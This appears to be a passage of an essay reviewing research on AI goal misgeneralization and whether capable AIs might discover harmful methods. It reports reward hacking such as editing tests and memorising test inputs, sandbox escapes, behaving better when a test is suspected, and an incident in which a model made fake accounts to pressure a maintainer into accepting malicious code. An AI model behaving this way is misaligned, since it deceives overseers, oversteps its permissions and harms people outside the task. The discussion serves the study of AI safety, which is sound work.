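The dust-collecting robot is adapted from Hubinger and colleagues' example. Their robot learned its goal in training, so it would belong in the right-hand column. The discovery route takes up the whole middle row. An AI can move down the table, as the hacker does when it starts to hide its plan.

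### Wrongly learned goals in language models

The work from 2019 and 2022 consists mostly of thought experiments and small agents in simple games. Researchers have since found or built similar failures in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a close counterpart of CoinRun. The correct answer in a biased training set is A, and the model learns to choose that position rather than the correct answer.

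In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a generalization failure. They trained a small language model to answer as one of two characters, with about equal probability. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labeled A correctly and refuses those labeled B, while Bob does the opposite. The researchers then rewarded the model for correct answers on questions labeled A only. Its accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, but its accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero, because the model always answered as Alice. The pattern also held when the characters gave the letter after the correct one instead of refusing, which requires knowing the correct one. Barzdukas and colleagues present this as proof that such failures can exist, and don't expect natural ones to look much like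 it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, tests whether a frontier model does what its grader rewards even when its users or developers want something else, which is roughly the merge-click goal. The researchers trained two copies of the model on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows how far the model follows the grader.

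Højmark and colleagues applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more. Whether the late version kept a promise to its supervisor also depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

It is less clear how far such goals spread. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups goal misgeneralization with *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on something narrow, such as harmful advice, makes it misbehave broadly. But in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, models learned to cheat often yet showed essentially no bad behaviour in tests where there was no reward they could at least guess at. The superhuman hacker needs a goal that persists over a long plan. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper reported that nobody there had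 yet seen goal misgeneralization produce such a goal. Following the grader within a single task, as o3 did, falls far short of that.

### What each diagnosis implies for a remedy

If the specification is at fault, the designers have to change what they reward, because more training examples won't help. An AI rewarded for its sponsor's happiness would get the highest reward for implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain, so adding that case to the training data would only teach the AI about it sooner.

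If the system learned the wrong goal under correct feedback, more varied training is the natural remedy, and it often works. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a similar result at Anthropic with a language model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. After safety training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More diverse safety training was one of the things that fixed this.

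A more systematic approach is to train for the smallest worst-case *regret*, the gap between what the agent achieves and what it could have achieved. Even rare situations then affect training if the agent does badly in them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) finds the method promising but not yet mature enough to prevent goal misgeneralization in all cases.

Shah and colleagues suggest methods for an AI that is pretending which exploit what the AI knows, such as examining its internal computation for signs that it recognises its own behaviour as unwanted. On the discovery route, the AI has no such knowledge until it has had the harmful idea.

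More varied training also helps less on the discovery route. The CoinRun researchers could move the coin because they knew where else it might go, and the agent could already reach it there. Developers can't show an AI examples of itself declining to use an ability it doesn't have. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this point in *Giving AIs safe motivations* about data on how an AI would behave if it were much more intelligent, or if nanotechnology existed. Developers can describe electrodes to a weak AI and reward it for refusing, but this only covers plans people have already thought of. Once the AI is strong enough to carry out a catastrophic plan, testing whether it will refuse is itself dangerous. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

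One response is to keep training the AI as its abilities grow. This may work if each round of training carries over to the next stage, but Barzdukas and colleagues built a model whose training didn't carry over. Training it on tasks dated 2025 improved its performance on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks dated 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks didn't improve its performance on 2027 tasks.

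The AI could also keep track of every goal that fits its training and ask a person whenever those goals would lead to different actions. Bribery could serve the goal "get clicks" but not "write useful code", so an AI that took both seriously would ask before bribing anyone, even if bribery had never come up in training. Shah and colleagues caution that such a system may be too timid if it acts only when an action fits all the candidate goals. The approach also depends on the right goal being among the candidates.

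Carlsmith sees one advantage in an AI that isn't faking. Because it isn't trying to hide how it will behave later, developers can study similar transitions in settings where mistakes are harmless. For example, they could give a weak AI a new tool in a sandbox and see whether it abandons the intended way of doing its job. But as AIs become more capable, they have dangerous options in more situations, so fewer of these experiments are safe to run.

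## Evidence from trained systems and the main objections

One way to test whether greater ability makes a flawed goal more harmful is to train systems of different strengths on the same flawed reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this with small agents in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They varied "optimization power", the range of policies an agent can effectively search, which is close to the idea of an option set. They mostly changed the size of the agent's neural network, but also how long it trained, how finely it could control its actions and how well it could observe its surroundings.

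Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, trained agents on them in four simulations and scored the agents by the true reward. The simulations covered highway traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall in larger networks? | Was there a sudden change of behaviour? |
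|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
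| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

### Cars, insulin and a pacifist pilot

In the clearest case, the agent controls a car that is about to merge onto a busy highway. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy measures average speed. Small networks let the car merge, which slows the other drivers a little. Larger networks stop the car on the ramp so that nobody on the highway has to brake. Cars on the highway greatly outnumber those on the ramp, so average speed rises. Average commute time also rises, because the people in the stopped car are stuck. Someone who had watched only the small networks would have had little reason to expect this, since stopping is a different plan rather than a more skilful way to merge.

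Some of the other failures are milder than a count of five suggests. In the COVID-19 simulation, larger networks impose restrictions sooner and keep both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Their true reward falls because it includes a political penalty for restricting people who can't yet see an outbreak. In the insulin simulation, larger networks lower the patient's risk of a dangerous drop in blood sugar, but the extra insulin costs more than the avoided emergency visits would have. A doctor might well prefer that policy, but it counts as a failure because Pan and colleagues took the point of view of a patient who is short of money.

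The "pacifist run" in Riverraid is a counterexample. The proxy rewards the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward is the ordinary game score. Larger networks fly better, so they survive longer and collect points for passing checkpoints, which improves both measures. But some agents found a bug that freezes the plane at the start of the level, where it can survive indefinitely without shooting or making progress.

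In most cases where the true reward fell, the proxy was still positively correlated with it, so someone spot-checking ordinary behaviour would probably have thought the proxy was adequate.

These results support the claim that a larger search can turn a tolerable proxy into a harmful one. They don't show a treacherous turn, because Pan and colleagues trained the small and large networks separately, so no single agent merged safely at first and later switched to stopping. Their experiment on training time comes closer. With the Riverraid proxy that gives too little weight to smooth movement, true reward at first rose along with the proxy and then fell as training went on, although larger networks had not done worse with that proxy. But training kept changing the agent, as it did in Tree Gridworld, so the experiment doesn't quite show an agent with a fixed goal finding a new option.

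### Language models

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't show the same pattern in language models. If the pattern held, newer and more capable models should game their instructions more. *EvilGenie* (2025) measured cheating on programming problems, such as editing the file that contains the tests, and found that among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found a similar trend on 30 larger programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agent can see tests that check each feature separately, but not a second set that combines the features as a real user would. Nearly every model passes the visible tests, so Zhao and colleagues treat the gap between the two scores as a measure of reward hacking, and they found that more capable models have smaller gaps.

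That measure counts some honest failures as hacking. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, which is plainly cheating. But an agent that honestly tries to build a database and can't get the parts to work together also has a gap. Some of the improvement in stronger models must therefore come from ordinary competence.

Such tests might miss the discovery route for a more basic reason. Every SpecBench task has a genuine solution that passes all the tests, so cheating can never score higher than honest work. It only saves effort, and a more capable model has less effort to save. Bostrom's electrodes, by contrast, make the sponsor happier than any amount of good service could. A benchmark where honest work can earn full marks provides little evidence about what a model would do if cheating scored higher than the best honest work.

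Cheating becomes more common when honest work is hard. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on text games and found that most cheated more as the games became harder. In SpecBench, the gap among the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, though with a lot of scatter. Developers tend to give better models harder jobs, so improvements on a fixed set of tasks may not carry over to the models' actual work.

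Two further results are closer to the case at issue because they concern a single model with more opportunities. When Zhao and colleagues let coding agents keep searching for better programs, the gap persisted, and in several settings it grew. With the longer search, the agents found better programs but also more ways to pass the tests without writing a better program. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, models that kept a memory from one game to the next tended to keep cheating once they had started. This is a small, harmless version of an AI that discovers an unintended method and then keeps using it.

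How a model was trained can matter at least as much as how capable it is. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a sibling model with additional reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey does not infer any general effect of scale from comparisons between models, since they also differ in training, prompts and architecture.

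In Anthropic's own tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files that were out of bounds in 39% of scenarios, while the newer Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Lack of skill is unlikely to explain the drop, because Mythos 5.2 also rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. However, it voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

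Siren, which Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before deployment, separately tests whether a model gets out of a weakened sandbox and what it does next. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, report that recent models still reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases but go on to misbehave far less often than earlier ones. Simple measures, including describing the sandbox's rules to the model and giving it a way to report holes, cut how often models reach outside by up to 96%. At least in tests, these models mostly seem to care about the rules, unlike an AI that would do anything to complete its task.

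### Testing the AI while it is weak

Developers could perhaps avoid the problem by testing an AI thoroughly before it is strong enough to do damage, which Danaher calls the safety test objection. He also points out that rejecting this objection is awkward, because if an AI that behaves well might always be about to turn, no amount of evidence could show that it is safe, and a dangerous one may already exist.

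Yudkowsky replies with an analogy to a con man. Suppose somebody is supposed to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion from you instead. If you asked this person for five-dollar bills on Tuesday and got them, you would learn almost nothing about whether they were a con man, because both an altruist and a con man would hand them over.

This is a good reply for the deceptive route, but on the discovery route the person hands over the five dollars on Tuesday in good faith and only works out on Wednesday morning how to take the ten billion. Tuesday's test accurately showed how the person behaved that day, but it may not apply to Wednesday, when the opportunities are different. Arbital compares this to drawing samples from one barrel to learn about another. The samples can't guarantee what the second barrel contains, but they are still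 informative if the two barrels are alike.

The safety test objection is stronger here than against a deceptive AI, because testers may see the AI's first clumsy discoveries while those discoveries are still harmless.

An incident in July 2026 roughly followed this pattern. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had left internet access switched on. According to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The model had found an unintended way to pursue its assigned task. People noticed the attempt, which failed and did no real-world harm, and the institute tightened its security. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the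 UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

Developers can't rely on getting such a warning, though, because some harmful plans may not have a feeble early version. Flattery is arguably a feeble version of the electrodes, but in the traffic simulation the agents went abruptly from letting the car merge to stopping it. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from visible trends would not catch every failure. They also tried to detect bad policies automatically, by comparing an agent's actions with those of a smaller network that people had already approved. The detectors did quite well on some tasks, but each one they reported in detail had at least one task where it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

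The other difficulty is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation with several models. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newer ones, behaved much better than its predecessors. They think this may be partly because its reasoning showed more awareness that someone might be evaluating its alignment. They left out GPT-6 Astra because it was too aware of being in a simulation for its results to be trustworthy.

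An AI that has not yet had a harmful idea should behave the same whether or not it suspects a test. If an AI behaves well only when it suspects one, it isn't necessarily a schemer, since it might just have learned what evaluators like to see. Either way, its test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave when it doesn't suspect a test.

### Knowing and caring

Another objection is that an AI clever enough to devise the electrodes would understand that its sponsor didn't want them. Bostrom grants that it might, but he replies that its final goal is to make people happy, and doing what the programmers had in mind is a separate goal that nobody gave it. It would therefore care about their intentions only when that was useful to its final goal. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works, has made a similar point by noting that people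 understand that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway.

The reply is sound if an AI's goal and its understanding of people are separate parts, as they would be if programmers wrote the goal in code. It is less obviously sound for a language model, which takes instructions in ordinary English and usually interprets them sensibly.

The researcher Matthew Barnett built a stronger objection on this in 2023. GPT-4 generally did what users meant rather than what they literally said. It could also tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and would give its judgement when asked. Barnett argued that MIRI had expected it to be hard to produce a function that scores outcomes as people would, and that GPT-4 was already close to being one. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AIs to be incapable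 of understanding them. Elsewhere he argued directly against Bostrom's story, saying that language models are already general AIs and are doing what people want, rather than feigning cooperation until they gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Yudkowsky answered that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict people's judgements. In his view, the hard part is making the AI's preferences reflect those judgements, and predicting them well doesn't do that. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, asked what problem the new function was supposed to solve, since an AI could always have consulted a human. One participant replied that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model's understanding can be part of the system that makes the decision. This seems a real advantage, but the system still might not act on what it understands.

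Bensinger also argued that a good grasp of language doesn't stop a goal that looks good from breaking down when an AI optimises it hard. Another commenter conceded more to Barnett, agreeing that present models care about our preferences, but he worried about whether they still would under far more optimisation pressure.

The replays of the July incident give some evidence on whether a model acts on the information it has. Järviniemi and colleagues edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work, adding more and more signs that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As the signs increased, the model more often answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked when they let it resume the task. Six of the seven models they tested often did the same, although for some the mismatch depended on how the researchers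 worded the question.

The models may not have knowingly disregarded the harm. During the task, Mythos 5 often concluded on poor grounds that the maintainer was simulated, and often did not consider the harm at all. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suggest that the model's safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, GPT-4's sensible answers to moral questions were weaker evidence than they seemed. People who monitor an AI's thoughts for bad intentions may also miss such reasoning, because the model has convinced itself that nobody will get hurt and so has no bad intention to detect.

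### What would count against the discovery route

If Barnett is right that language models behave well sincerely, that is strong evidence that they are not on the deceptive route. But the discovery route also begins with sincere good behaviour, so this behaviour is only weak evidence about whether the models are on that route or simply safe.

This means optimists can't treat a good record as settling the matter. But it also lets a believer in the discovery route explain away any amount of good behaviour by saying that the AI isn't clever enough yet. Danaher's complaint about evidence applies to that reply too, since the idea is worth little if nothing could count against it.

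Barnett's evidence does count against one assumption that Bostrom's example shares with the theorems on capability and catastrophe: that the AI always maximises its goal. Bostrom's book and many discussions of it are online, so language models have been trained on descriptions of the electrode plan and can explain it to anyone who asks. Yet a model asked to cheer someone up gives no sign of treating brain surgery as the ideal answer that it can't deliver. So for harmful plans that people have already written about, models can describe the plan and no turn has followed. But they still lack the means to carry out such plans, and they may behave differently with plans that nobody has thought of.

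Better evidence would come from an AI that has found a harmful method and could score higher by using it, but doesn't use it even when it believes nobody is watching. One such case would prove little. The discovery route would look unlikely for AIs of that kind if the result held over several generations of increasingly capable models, for loopholes their training never covered, and even when developers raised the reward for cheating. The fall from 39% to 3.1% would be a good start if Mythos 5.2 were less likely to suspect that it was being tested.

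Evidence in favour would be a single system that does its job as intended for a long time and then, without retraining, switches to a harmful method because it has found one that works better. The closest examples are the models that kept cheating at text games, but they did nothing more harmful than that.
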